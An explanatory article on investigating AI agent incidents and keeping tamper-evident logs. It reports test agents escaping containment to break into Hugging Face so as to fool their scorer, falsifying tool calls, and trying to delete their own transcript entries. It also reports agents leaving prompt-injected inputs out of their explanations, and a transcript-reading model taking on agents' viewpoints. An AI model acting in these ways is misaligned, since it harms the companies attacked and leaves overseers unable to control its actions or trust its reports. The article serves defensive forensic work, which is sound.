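Even if the colleague is guilty, an investigator who accused them would be right without having shown it. Yun and colleagues measured how often AI models make this mistake when they read an agent's logs. They used saved runs from AgentDojo, a public test environment for prompt injection, with agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers asked each agent to explain every action before calling a tool and to list the labels of the inputs it had relied on, such as "in-3".

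They selected 96 runs, half without an attack and half with a simple planted instruction, regardless of whether the attack had worked. In 64 of them, covering 13 tasks, the agent had passed a value that they could trace, such as an account number, to a tool. The researchers asked three questions about each value:

- Did it appear in the user's own request?
- Which earlier outside records contained it?
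- Which of those records did the agent's explanation cite?

The records that contain the value *s* and appear in the agent's explanation of action *a* form the set *J*(*s*, *a*) = *H*(*s*, *a*) ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* ∈ *B*ₐ}. Here *H*(*s*, *a*) is the set of outside records that came before the action and contain the value, *B*ₐ is the set of labels in the explanation, and *m* is a table that matches each label to a record. Without the table, an investigator can work out *J* only if *H*(*s*, *a*) or *B*ₐ is empty.

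Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the logs with and without this table. In 28 of the 64 cases, the evidence was not enough to answer the last question without the table, so the right response was to decline.

| Response in those 28 cases | Luna, no table | Luna, with table | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly declined to answer | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
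| Gave a full answer that the evidence supported | 0 | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| Made an unsupported claim | 21 | 5 | 26 | 4 |
| Unsupported claims that were nevertheless correct | 12 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Luna's other two answers with the table were wrong without making an unsupported claim.

Even without the table, Sonnet found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases. It usually gave a definite answer about which record the label referred to, and 22 of its 26 unsupported claims were correct. But nothing in the evidence distinguished those 22 from the four that were wrong, and an investigator who relied on Sonnet would have reported all 26 with the same confidence.

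A test that checks only whether answers are correct would largely miss this problem. Across all 64 cases, adding the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number that Sonnet's evidence justified from 26 to 49. For Luna, matching answers rose from 43 to 49 and justified answers from 38 to 49.

Asking a second model would not have been a reliable safeguard, because in 11 cases without the table both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. Replacing the labels with meaningless codes reduced Luna's unsupported claims from 21 to 14, but Sonnet again made 26. A program that only searched text and looked up labels answered or declined correctly every time. Even with the full table, each model got 15 of the 64 answers wrong, so investigators would do better to use such a program for questions of this kind.

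The researchers removed the table themselves, so their results do not show how often real logs lack one. They tested one simulated bank and no human investigators, who might guess more or less often than the models. Still, the practical advice takes little effort to follow. If the purchasing agent cites "in-3" and its harness did not save what "in-3" referred to, the investigator can report that the intruder's message contained the account number, but not that the agent cited the message.

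### The agent's explanation is testimony

Investigators should treat an agent's explanation like a witness's statement, which may be useful but needs checking against other records.

In a separate set of tests, Yun and colleagues delivered 54 attacks. In four cases, an agent read the planted text and then took an unauthorised action. In all four, the agent's explanation for its first unauthorised action omitted the input containing the attack, although in two of them the agent had cited that input earlier. All four cases involved GPT-5.4 mini and the same bill-paying task, so they are weak evidence of how common such omissions are, but they show that an explanation can leave out the record an investigator is looking for.

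Explanations can also make investigators overconfident. When the two models had only the tool logs, they correctly declined in all 64 cases to say what the agent had cited. When they also had the agent's explanations, but not the table, Luna made 27 unsupported claims and Sonnet 28. The explanations did not help them find the value in earlier records. Luna's correct answers fell from 60 to 55 and Sonnet's from 64 to 63, differences small enough to be due to chance.

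An attacker might also try to influence the agent's explanation. The researchers planned an attack to make the agent blame a harmless input, but they never tested it because the attack text did not reach the agent in any of the 214 completed runs.

An explanation the agent wrote before acting is usually better evidence than one requested the next day. If someone asks the purchasing agent on Tuesday why it changed the bank details on Monday, the model will answer from whatever is then in its context. If compaction has removed the intruder's message, the answer could still sound plausible. If the answer attributes the change to an email from the supplier, the investigator can check whether the agent received such an email and whether it contains the new account number. If the email contains only the old number, the explanation is wrong about where the new one came from, but that does not prove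 the agent meant to mislead anyone.

### What a replay can show

Investigators can also test an explanation by giving the model the same inputs again and seeing whether it repeats the action. Yun and colleagues did this for one incident, running it twice with the suspect input and twice without. The unauthorised action did not recur in any of the four runs, so the test did not show whether the input had caused it. Even an instruction that works one time in five will fail in both of two replays 64% of the time.

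A successful replay would be more useful. Suppose the purchasing agent changes the bank details in 18 of 20 replays with the intruder's message and in none of 20 without it. That would be strong evidence that the message can cause the change, but not proof that it did so at 10:04, because the investigator had to rebuild the context from surviving records. If an email that nobody kept also contained the account number, the agent might have acted on that email instead.

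The model may also have changed since the incident, and a hosted model can give different answers to identical inputs even with settings meant to reduce randomness. Before any replay, the investigator should disconnect the agent's tools from real accounts, because a replay that reproduces the attack would otherwise change the supplier's bank details again.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their ability to exploit software flaws and had meant to keep them off the internet. The case shows how much investigators can reconstruct from agents' logs, but not how well they can recover a deleted prompt injection, since the attack did not involve one.

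Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers the period from 9 to 13 July. Its companion replay gives a total of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions largely from logs on a sandbox, an online environment for running code, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. It retrieved the logs while fighting off the intrusion and matched them with logs from its own systems. Where the two sets of logs agree, the evidence is strong because different systems wrote them. For what the agents did outside Hugging Face's systems, it probably had to rely on the sandbox logs alone.

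Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, but the agents may have taken more. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company described its material as the "full attacker action log". In a later summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company said it had retrieved only some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and had deciphered most but not all of the encrypted material.

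Hugging Face says the successful route was hidden among thousands of failed attempts and was impractical to reconstruct by hand. The company used AI to build the timeline, list the exposed credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity, which by its account took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to an outside provider.

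More evidence turned up in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how outside investigators found public short links in which the agents had stored pieces of code, and reassembled more than 80,000 payloads from them. Hugging Face had known that the agents used link shorteners, but not about these links. The company said that the payloads duplicated material it already had. Payloads are different from actions, so the larger number does not mean that Hugging Face had missed 60,000 actions. But its investigators had not found every copy, although these links had been public for more than two months.

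### What OpenAI's records added

Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents did, but were weaker evidence of how many there were and what they wanted. In its summary, Hugging Face refers to a single agent and concludes that it was trying to steal the answers to its test. Two investigators from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research had access to about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, including the agents' reasoning. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

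The agents' reasoning is also testimony, but the investigators had good reason to give it some weight. The agents wrote it as they worked, and although many wanted to tamper with the record of their actions, they seemed uninterested in manipulating their reasoning.

Even these transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the times. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from an improvised message board that the agents had used to coordinate, and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't replay its decisions.

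In over 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. The examples the investigators found were small and obvious. In one, the recorded command could not have produced the recorded result. The agents could not hide the results they received or the steps they took to prepare the falsification, so the transcripts could still show what an agent had read, even where they were wrong about what it had done. Logs from the systems the agent acted on would be the best check, provided the agent could not alter those as well.

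Some agents also wanted to remove earlier entries from their transcripts. The investigators found no case of an agent succeeding, but could not rule it out. Agents could delete the log copies inside their own containers, and some did, even though they recognised that OpenAI probably had another copy.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was also one of the two models in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An instruction planted in a log can also mislead the model an investigator uses to read it, just as it could mislead any other agent.

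### Why OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July

OpenAI had seen parts of the problem before the intrusion. On 27 June a security alert led its staff to agents that were using an internal software store as a message board. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator-level access to the store. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise at the time that the message board was significant, and testing resumed on 7 July.

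| Date | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Nothing that linked its agents to Hugging Face | An AI agent system had broken in, but not which model was behind it |
| 17 July | The public disclosure; it asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected | That OpenAI was a concerned customer |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in its own research systems | No known change |
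| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials were among files its agents had stored elsewhere | It had already replaced two of those credentials |

Hugging Face and OpenAI had each been investigating one end of the same attack. The agents had worked through a sandbox at another company, so Hugging Face could not trace the traffic directly back to OpenAI. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned its own systems and showed no connection to Hugging Face. Its investigators traced an earlier test run to an account on an outside storage platform, where the agents had kept stolen data and tools. They saved the public files there as well as removing them, and found the credentials in the saved copies. If they had only deleted the files, they might have missed the connection.

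The matching credentials suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident, but did not prove it, since two attackers could have obtained them. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the hostname of OpenAI's software store and the same storage account in its own investigation. The three matches together would be very hard to explain as coincidence. It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname. If it had noticed by 17 July, telling OpenAI that day might have revealed the connection three days earlier.

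### Deleted query jobs in the Salesloft Drift thefts

According to Google, attackers used stolen access tokens from at least 8 to 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, a Salesloft application that the companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts. The attackers then tried to remove the evidence by deleting the query jobs, the saved requests that had extracted the data, but the most useful evidence, the event logs, remained intact.

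A company that checked only its list of query jobs might have concluded that nobody had exported anything, much as the purchasing company might find nothing in its messaging channel after 10:06. The company could still confirm the theft from the surviving logs, presumably because the stolen tokens did not allow the attackers to change them. Google found that the attackers searched the exported data for passwords and access keys to other systems, so each company also needed the logs to work out which records had been taken and which credentials to replace.

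## Making changes to a log detectable

Unlike the companies in the Salesloft Drift case, the purchasing company can't count on intact logs if the intruder has reached the machine that stores the agent's transcript. If that machine kept a tamper-evident log, the intruder could still delete the 10:03 message, but anyone who checked the log afterwards could tell that it had changed.

### A chain of hashes

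The simplest tamper-evident log stores a hash beside each record, calculated from that record and the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ *r*(*i*))

Here *r*(*i*) is record number *i*, *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash is computed partly from the one before it, so the latest hash depends on every record in the log.

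Suppose the transcript contains five records.

| Record | What it contains | Hash stored beside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:15, tool call for a routine update | *h*(1) = *H*(*h*(0) ‖ *r*(1)) |
| 2 | 09:15, result of the update | *h*(2) = *H*(*h*(1) ‖ *r*(2)) |
| 3 | 10:03, the intruder's message | *h*(3) = *H*(*h*(2) ‖ *r*(3)) |
| 4 | 10:04, tool call to change the bank details | *h*(4) = *H*(*h*(3) ‖ *r*(4)) |
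| 5 | 10:04, result of the change | *h*(5) = *H*(*h*(4) ‖ *r*(5)) |

The intruder deletes record 3 and its hash. A verifier who recalculates the chain from the start gets values that match the stored *h*(1) and *h*(2). Record 4 now follows record 2 in the file, so the verifier next calculates *H*(*h*(2) ‖ *r*(4)). The harness used *h*(3) instead of *h*(2) when it calculated the stored *h*(4), so the two results differ and verification fails. If the verifier continues from the stored *h*(4), the result for record 5 matches the stored *h*(5), so the change must lie between records 2 and 4.

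The chain can also authenticate a copy of the missing record found elsewhere. If a backup contains record 3, the investigator can put it back and recalculate. If *h*(4) now matches, the copy is exactly what the harness recorded.

### Why a chain is not enough

The hash function is public, so the intruder can use it too. After deleting record 3, they can replace *h*(4) with *H*(*h*(2) ‖ *r*(4)) and recalculate *h*(5) from the new value, and every check will then pass. Even in a log of a million short records, recalculating the hashes would take an ordinary computer seconds.

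Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the intruder deletes records 3, 4 and 5, the first two hashes are still correct, and the agent appears to have done nothing after 09:15.

Both attacks succeed because the intruder controls everything the verifier looks at. To prevent them, the verifier needs something the intruder cannot produce or change, such as a value made with a secret key or a copy of a hash stored on another machine.

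### Signatures and erased keys

The harness could sign each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key could check the signature. An intruder who can edit the log file but doesn't have the private key couldn't sign the recalculated hashes. But the harness needs the key to sign, so an intruder who takes over its machine can usually sign too. Signatures also don't reveal truncation, since the signature on *h*(2) is still valid after the later records are deleted.

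In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a more realistic goal, forward integrity. An intruder who takes over a machine should not be able to alter the entries from before the takeover without detection. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, achieve this by replacing the key after every entry:

1. Before logging starts, the machine shares a secret key, *A*(0), with a trusted computer elsewhere.
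2. For each record, it encrypts the text and adds the encrypted version to a hash chain.
3. It uses the current key to calculate a tag for the new hash. Nobody can produce the right tag without that key.
4. It calculates the next key as a hash of the current one, *A*(*j* + 1) = *H*(*A*(*j*)), and erases the current one.

An intruder who takes over at 10:06, after five records, finds only the key for the next record. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys. They can delete record 3 and recalculate the hashes, but they can't make valid tags for the two records that follow. The trusted computer can calculate every key from *A*(0), so it will detect the change.

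This also makes truncation detectable. An intruder who cuts the log back to two records needs the erased third key to add anything after the second, including the special record that closes a log. The shortened log therefore has no closing record. A crash can have the same result, so an investigator who finds such a log should look for other signs of a crash.

If the intruder takes over before the machine has replaced a key, they can still forge the record that the key protects. Anyone who has *A*(0) can also forge the entire log, so the company could not give *A*(0) to a customer or an opposing party in court to check the records. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that someone can verify a log without being able to forge it.

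### Nitro and the problem of lost entries

The delay between an event and the protection of its log entry matters most when the computer under attack is also the one keeping the log. Many systems queue log entries and process them a moment later, by which time the intruder may have full control. *KennyLoggings*, an earlier system, therefore tags entries inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, before they reach the queue.

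*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a faster system for Linux. Nitro logs system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. The paper compares it with QuickLog2, the best earlier system of this kind, and with eAudit, a fast logger without cryptographic protection. The systems lost very different amounts of data in seven stress tests.

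| System | Tamper-evident? | Log data lost, lowest to highest across the tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.9–98.0% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 9.8–52.1% |
| eAudit | No | 0–4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2.2% |

Nitro also performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under stress and 2 to 10 times better with everyday software such as Firefox. The poor result for eAudit with added cryptography suggests that Nitro's advantage comes mostly from how it handles entries before and after tagging them. The stress workloads are deliberately extreme, and a normal office computer would lose far less.

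Nitro seems to tag entries before it stores them. If so, an entry lost through overload would make verification fail, just as a deleted one would. A failed check would therefore be weaker evidence of tampering if the machine was overloaded at the time than if it was idle.

Nitro also fixes a weakness in KennyLoggings, which stores its tags unencrypted beside the entries. An intruder can delete the latest entries and replace the current tag with an older one, and the shortened log will still pass verification. Nitro prevents this by encrypting the tags it stores. If someone has changed a Nitro log, an auditor can still trust the entries up to the last stored tag that matches. QuickLog2 has one tag for a whole batch, so an auditor learns only that something in the batch has changed.

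An optional version, Nitro-R, discards repeated entries to reduce overhead. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 34%, but its detailed results give 24% in the stress tests and 11% with everyday software. The paper recommends ordinary Nitro for banks and other organisations that need complete logs.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is an awkward way to prove that one record is in a log. The verifier has to follow the chain from that record to the end, so the company has to hand over all the later records, or at least their hashes. For a record in the middle of a log of one million records, the hashes alone take up about 16 megabytes.

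A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The log software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until it has a single hash, the root. If *L*1 to *L*5 are the hashes of the five records, one common arrangement gives:

root = *H*( *H*( *H*(*L*1 ‖ *L*2) ‖ *H*(*L*3 ‖ *L*4) ) ‖ *L*5 )

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the company supplies the record and three hashes: *L*4, *H*(*L*1 ‖ *L*2) and *L*5. The verifier hashes the record to get *L*3, then combines it with *L*4, the result with *H*(*L*1 ‖ *L*2), and that result with *L*5. If the final value equals a root the verifier already trusts, the record is in the log. The verifier learns nothing about the text of the other four records except hashes derived from it.

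This inclusion proof needs about one hash for each level of the tree. Twenty levels can hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a log of one million records needs about 20 hashes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof takes about 640 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) tested a tree of this kind on a log of 80 million events. A proof took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. The tree's proofs were larger than 27 levels of hashes would require, probably because they can follow two paths through the tree and also include labels for searching. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, which is fast enough for an agent's transcript because transcripts grow much more slowly.

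A tree also allows a consistency proof, which shows that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. Suppose the log grows from five records to seven. The company supplies the hash that covers records 1 to 4, plus *L*5, *L*6 and *L*7. The verifier can calculate both the old and new roots from these four values. If both match, the first five records are still there in the same order.

Crosby and Wallach also show how to prove that a search result is complete. If the harness labels every change of bank details as important, the software can carry that label up the tree and include it in the hashes. An auditor who asks for all such changes can then check that none are missing. In the purchasing case, this could help show whether the agent changed any other supplier's details, provided the harness had labelled the records correctly.

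The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) traces the system's method to Crosby and Wallach's paper. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that such a log needs proofs because its operator might benefit from leaving a record out, or from adding one today and removing it tomorrow.

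Whoever controls the log can still delete record 3 and build a new tree from the other four, just as they could recalculate a chain. The change is detectable only if somebody else has kept the old root.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

A checkpoint is a signed statement of how many records a log contains and what its root is. It is useful only if the company stores it where neither the log's operator nor an intruder can change it. One way is to send it to witnesses, independent parties who each remember the last checkpoint they accepted. A witness signs a new checkpoint only if it receives a valid consistency proof. Witnesses never need to see the records, so the purchasing company could use outside witnesses without showing them its messages.

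Witnesses also protect against a dishonest operator who keeps two versions of the log. The operator could show an auditor a tree that includes the 10:03 message and an investigator a tree that doesn't. Each tree would pass every check on its own, so the auditor and investigator would discover the difference only by comparing roots.

The number of witnesses that have to be honest depends on how many signatures readers require. Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers accept any checkpoint that three have signed. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. In general, if readers require *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses would have to sign both checkpoints. Requiring four out of five raises this number from one to three, but the log then can't get a new checkpoint when two witnesses are offline.

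Before the idea had this name, Schneier and Kelsey described machines that enter one another's latest hashes in their own logs, so that an intruder would have to alter several logs at once to hide a change. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) applies a similar method to services that do not trust each other.

Someone has to check the log's checkpoints for tampering. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors can save effort by checking a random selection, because an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly get caught. If auditors check one in ten, an operator who tampers with 50 checkpoints has about a 0.5% chance of escaping. But an intruder who tampers with only one has a 90% chance, and the intruder in the purchasing case needs to remove only one message. Auditors should therefore check every checkpoint in a small log.

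### When to take a checkpoint

Suppose the intruder takes over the log host, the machine that stores the log, at 10:06. The outcome depends on when the last checkpoint was.

| Checkpoints | What happens if the intruder removes the 10:03 record |
|---|---|
| 10:00 and 10:10 | The 10:00 checkpoint does not cover the record. The intruder rebuilds the log without it, and at 10:10 the witnesses sign the false version |
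| 10:00, 10:05 and 10:10 | The 10:05 checkpoint covers the record. The intruder cannot produce a consistency proof at 10:10, and the witnesses refuse to sign |

With the first schedule, the intruder can rewrite the 10:03 record until 10:10. After that, the witnesses' signatures make the false log look trustworthy. With the second schedule, the intruder might try to avoid detection by sending nothing at 10:10, so witnesses should treat a late checkpoint as a warning.

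A 10:05 checkpoint would not help if the intruder had controlled the log host since before 10:03 and removed the record at 10:04. More frequent checkpoints reduce this risk but do not eliminate it. With one every minute, a record is exposed for 30 seconds on average, and a minute at most, before a checkpoint covers it. Erased keys provide some protection between checkpoints, because they would protect the 10:03 record from an intruder who arrived at 10:06 even without a 10:05 checkpoint.

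For a risky action, the harness could wait for a checkpoint. It would log the message at 10:03, get the witnesses' signatures and check an inclusion proof before letting the agent change the bank details. The instruction would then be fixed in the log before it could do any harm. The company would have to accept a short delay and decide what the agent should do when the witnesses don't answer.

Checkpoints can also date records without relying on the harness's clock. If the log had two records at the 10:00 checkpoint and five at the 10:05 checkpoint, record 3 was added between those times, regardless of its timestamp.

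### Write-once storage and blockchains

Witnesses can show that the 10:03 message is missing but cannot restore it, because they have only hashes. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or paper. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

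A company can also publish its roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain and that is very expensive to rewrite. Crosby and Wallach describe an older version of this idea, publishing the latest root in a newspaper.

| | Write-once storage | Public blockchain | Witnessed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it preserves | The full records | Root hashes | Root hashes |
| Cost | Space for every record, and sometimes special hardware | A fee for each transaction, which many logs can share | Running or hiring a few witnesses |
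| Delay before a record is fixed | Almost none, if the harness writes each record immediately | With Bitcoin, about ten minutes for a first confirmation and often an hour for more certainty | The time until the next checkpoint, which the company chooses |
| Whom one has to trust | The maker or provider of the storage, and its administrators | Enough of the network's operators | Enough of the witnesses |

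How well "write-once" storage protects a log depends on how it prevents rewriting. A disc that physically cannot be rewritten gives strong protection until somebody destroys it. Commercial appliances and cloud services usually enforce the rule in software, and Crosby and Wallach caution that such appliances are secure only if they work correctly. Some research systems write every entry to separate hardware before the computer may continue, so an intruder has no time to interfere. According to the Nitro paper, these systems slow the computer considerably and are impractical in the cloud because they need special equipment.

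With a blockchain, the company doesn't have to find witnesses or persuade anyone that they are independent. But Bitcoin is too slow to fix the 10:03 record by 10:05, and the time on a Bitcoin block can be wrong by an hour or more. A published root also shows only that one version of the log existed, not that there were no others. An operator could publish the roots of two conflicting logs and later reveal whichever was more convenient. A witness that keeps the previous checkpoint would refuse the second root.

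For most companies, a witnessed log combined with write-once copies of the records is probably the best choice. The copies preserve the text, and the witnesses' checkpoints would reveal a change if the storage failed or an administrator interfered with it. A blockchain makes more sense when the people who need to check the log cannot agree on any witnesses.

### Signatures that have to last

Someone may need to verify a checkpoint years after it was made, so its signature has to remain hard to forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move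 their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

A company that starts a tamper-evident log now should therefore sign its checkpoints with one of the post-quantum methods. Those signatures take up a few kilobytes or more instead of under a hundred bytes, but even at one checkpoint a minute, the smaller post-quantum ones would add only a few megabytes a day. A company with an older log can protect all its earlier records by putting a new signature on the latest root, which covers them, instead of signing every past checkpoint again.

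The hashes themselves are probably safe. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards relies entirely on hash functions and can use SHA-256, so a serious weakness in SHA-256 would have affected that standard too.

### What an intact log cannot prove

A count kept outside the harness can reveal an event that the harness never recorded. If the accounting system carried out 40 changes for the agent in a day and the log contains 39 tool calls, one is missing, even if the log passes verification. Hashes, signatures and witnesses can't reveal the missing event, and neither can numbering the records, because the harness numbers only what it writes.

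The recorder may also have logged false entries. In a message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey warns that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". An intruder who had controlled the harness since 09:50 could have invented a message from the colleague and logged it at 10:03. The message would have valid tags and the witnesses would sign the checkpoint, so the colleague would find it harder to dispute than if the company had kept an ordinary text file. Schneier and Kelsey describe a similar trick, in which an intruder hides the time of the real break-in by logging a fake one hours later.

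Finally, a complete and accurately recorded log can still contain false statements. If the intruder's message claimed that the supplier had changed banks, an inclusion proof would show that the harness recorded the claim, but the company would still have to phone the supplier to find out whether it was true.

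## Recording an agent's inputs and actions

A tamper-evident log protects only the records it contains, so the purchasing company also has to decide which software should write the log, when to write each record and what it should include.

### Where to place a recorder

A company can record an agent's work at four points. The first is the harness, which often saves a transcript already. The second is a tool gateway, a service that tool calls pass through on their way to the tool. The third is a model gateway, which requests to the model pass through in the same way. It resembles a relay, except that the company runs it. The fourth is the operating system, where software can record what happens on the agent's machine.

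| Recorder | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Incoming messages and their senders, the context, tool calls and results | What a program does once the agent has started it |
| Tool gateway | Tool calls, approvals and results | What the model read; actions that bypass the gateway |
| Model gateway | The exact request to the model, and the reply | Whether the harness carried out the tool calls in the reply; a message's sender, if the harness left that out of the context |
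| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections on the agent's machine | The reason for an action; anything that happens on other machines |

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that an agent can escape a recorder in the harness with a single shell command. A recorder in the operating system would capture the command's effects but not their purpose, because a harmless script and a malicious one can both appear as a program writing a file. Their tool, AgentSight, tries to link effects to purpose. It reads the agent's exchanges with the model inside the encryption library, where they are still plain text, and matches each reply with the events that follow within half a second. It slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

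AgentSight follows only the programs that the agent started, so it can miss an action that another program carries out later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling each file the agent writes with the model exchange that led to it. A program that later opens or runs the file inherits the label. In one test, AgentLoupe traced a scheduled job back to the conversation in which the agent had created it. In another, it traced a command to an instruction saved in a file during an earlier session.

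AgentLoupe slowed its test tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. The evidence for its accuracy is limited because Bao and colleagues staged only two cases and have not measured how often labels are wrong or missing. AgentLoupe also cuts off any piece of model traffic longer than about 128 KB, so it may not preserve a long context in full, although it marks the cut. An intruder with administrator rights on the agent's machine could probably switch off either system.

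### Two recorders under separate control

A company should have at least two recorders under separate control, and the agent should not be able to change the records in either. For the purchasing agent, a model gateway and a tool gateway would work well together, because the first captures the input and the second captures the action. They should run on different machines with different administrators. If an intruder in the harness changed a requested account number from 4471 to 9032, the model gateway would record a tool call with 4471 and the tool gateway would record one with 9032. Comparing records in this way could have helped expose the falsified tool calls in the Hugging Face case.

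The agent will always influence what the recorders write, because they record its requests, but it should not be able to edit earlier entries or add entries that belong to someone else. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) describe *LogAct*, a system from Meta that lets each component add only certain types of entry. The component that carries out actions can add results but not approvals. The researchers acknowledge that an unsafe action could alter this component so that it misreports what it does. Someone would then have to compare the log with the system the agent acted on, which in the purchasing case is the accounting system.

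*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format, recommends that a company keep a searchable copy and an append-only copy of the log, have someone other than the agent's operator run the append-only copy, and compare the two every hour or day. This would expose a change to either copy. It would not reveal that the recorder had failed to capture a message, because both copies come from that recorder and would lack the message.

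The two gateways also share a weakness because both receive their data from the harness. If an intruder in the harness added an invented message to the context, the model gateway would accurately record the request that contained it. Investigators would need the messaging service's own copy to notice. Each recorder also costs money and creates another store of confidential text to protect. A small company might reasonably settle for one gateway and the accounting system's log, which gives it a second source for the agent's actions but not for its inputs.

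### What one record should contain

Here is what a company should record about the tool call at 10:04.

| Field | What to store | In the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The full request to the model, or references to stored copies of every part | The context, including the 10:03 message |
| Source and sender | Where each part came from, the sender's account and the service's message number | The shared channel, the colleague's account and the number of the deleted message |
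| Time | When the sender posted the input, when the agent read it and when the tool ran, with the clock used for each | 10:02, 10:03 and 10:04 |
| Model and settings | The exact model version, its settings, the tools on offer and the harness version | Whatever was in use that morning |
| Tool call | The call as the model produced it and as the harness sent it | The new account number, the same in both |
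| Approval | Who approved the call, when, and the text they saw; or the rule that made approval unnecessary | No approval, and no rule requiring one |
| Result | The tool's reply, with the values before and after | The old and new account numbers |
| Links | The previous record, the records of the inputs and the origin of any memory note | The record of the 10:03 message |

An agent's log can omit part of the model's exact input. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon harness that keeps an append-only log of messages, tool calls and results and computes the model's context from it. The harness also adds a few notes to each request, depending on which model will receive it, but does not log them. To reproduce a request exactly, an investigator therefore needs those notes and the version of the software that assembled the request.

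*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields that record much of the same information: the proposed action, policy checks, human approval, the action as executed, its effects, the sources of the context, the software versions and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning because reasoning varies between models, can be confidential, and providers may forbid customers to log it. These are reasons for care, but in the Hugging Face case the agents' reasoning was the best evidence of what they were trying to do. A company that receives the reasoning and is allowed to keep it should do so, and should label it as the agent's own account.

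The approval field should come from the approval system itself. Otherwise a fabricated trail of approvals in a message, like the one Zhao and colleagues tested, could end up in the log and look genuine. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a digital signature that ties the approver to the specific action.

The links should include any labels the agent uses for its inputs. If the agent gives "in-3" as its source, the log should show which message that label refers to.

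### Storing each input once

Saving the exact input for every call can take a lot of space, because the harness usually sends the whole context again each time. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls and each adds 1 KB. The first request is 1 KB long, the second 2 KB and the last 200 KB. Saving them all takes

1 + 2 + … + 200 = (200 × 201) / 2 = 20,100 KB,

or about 20 MB. Saving each new item once takes only 200 KB. The recorder can file each item under its hash, and later records can refer to it by that hash.

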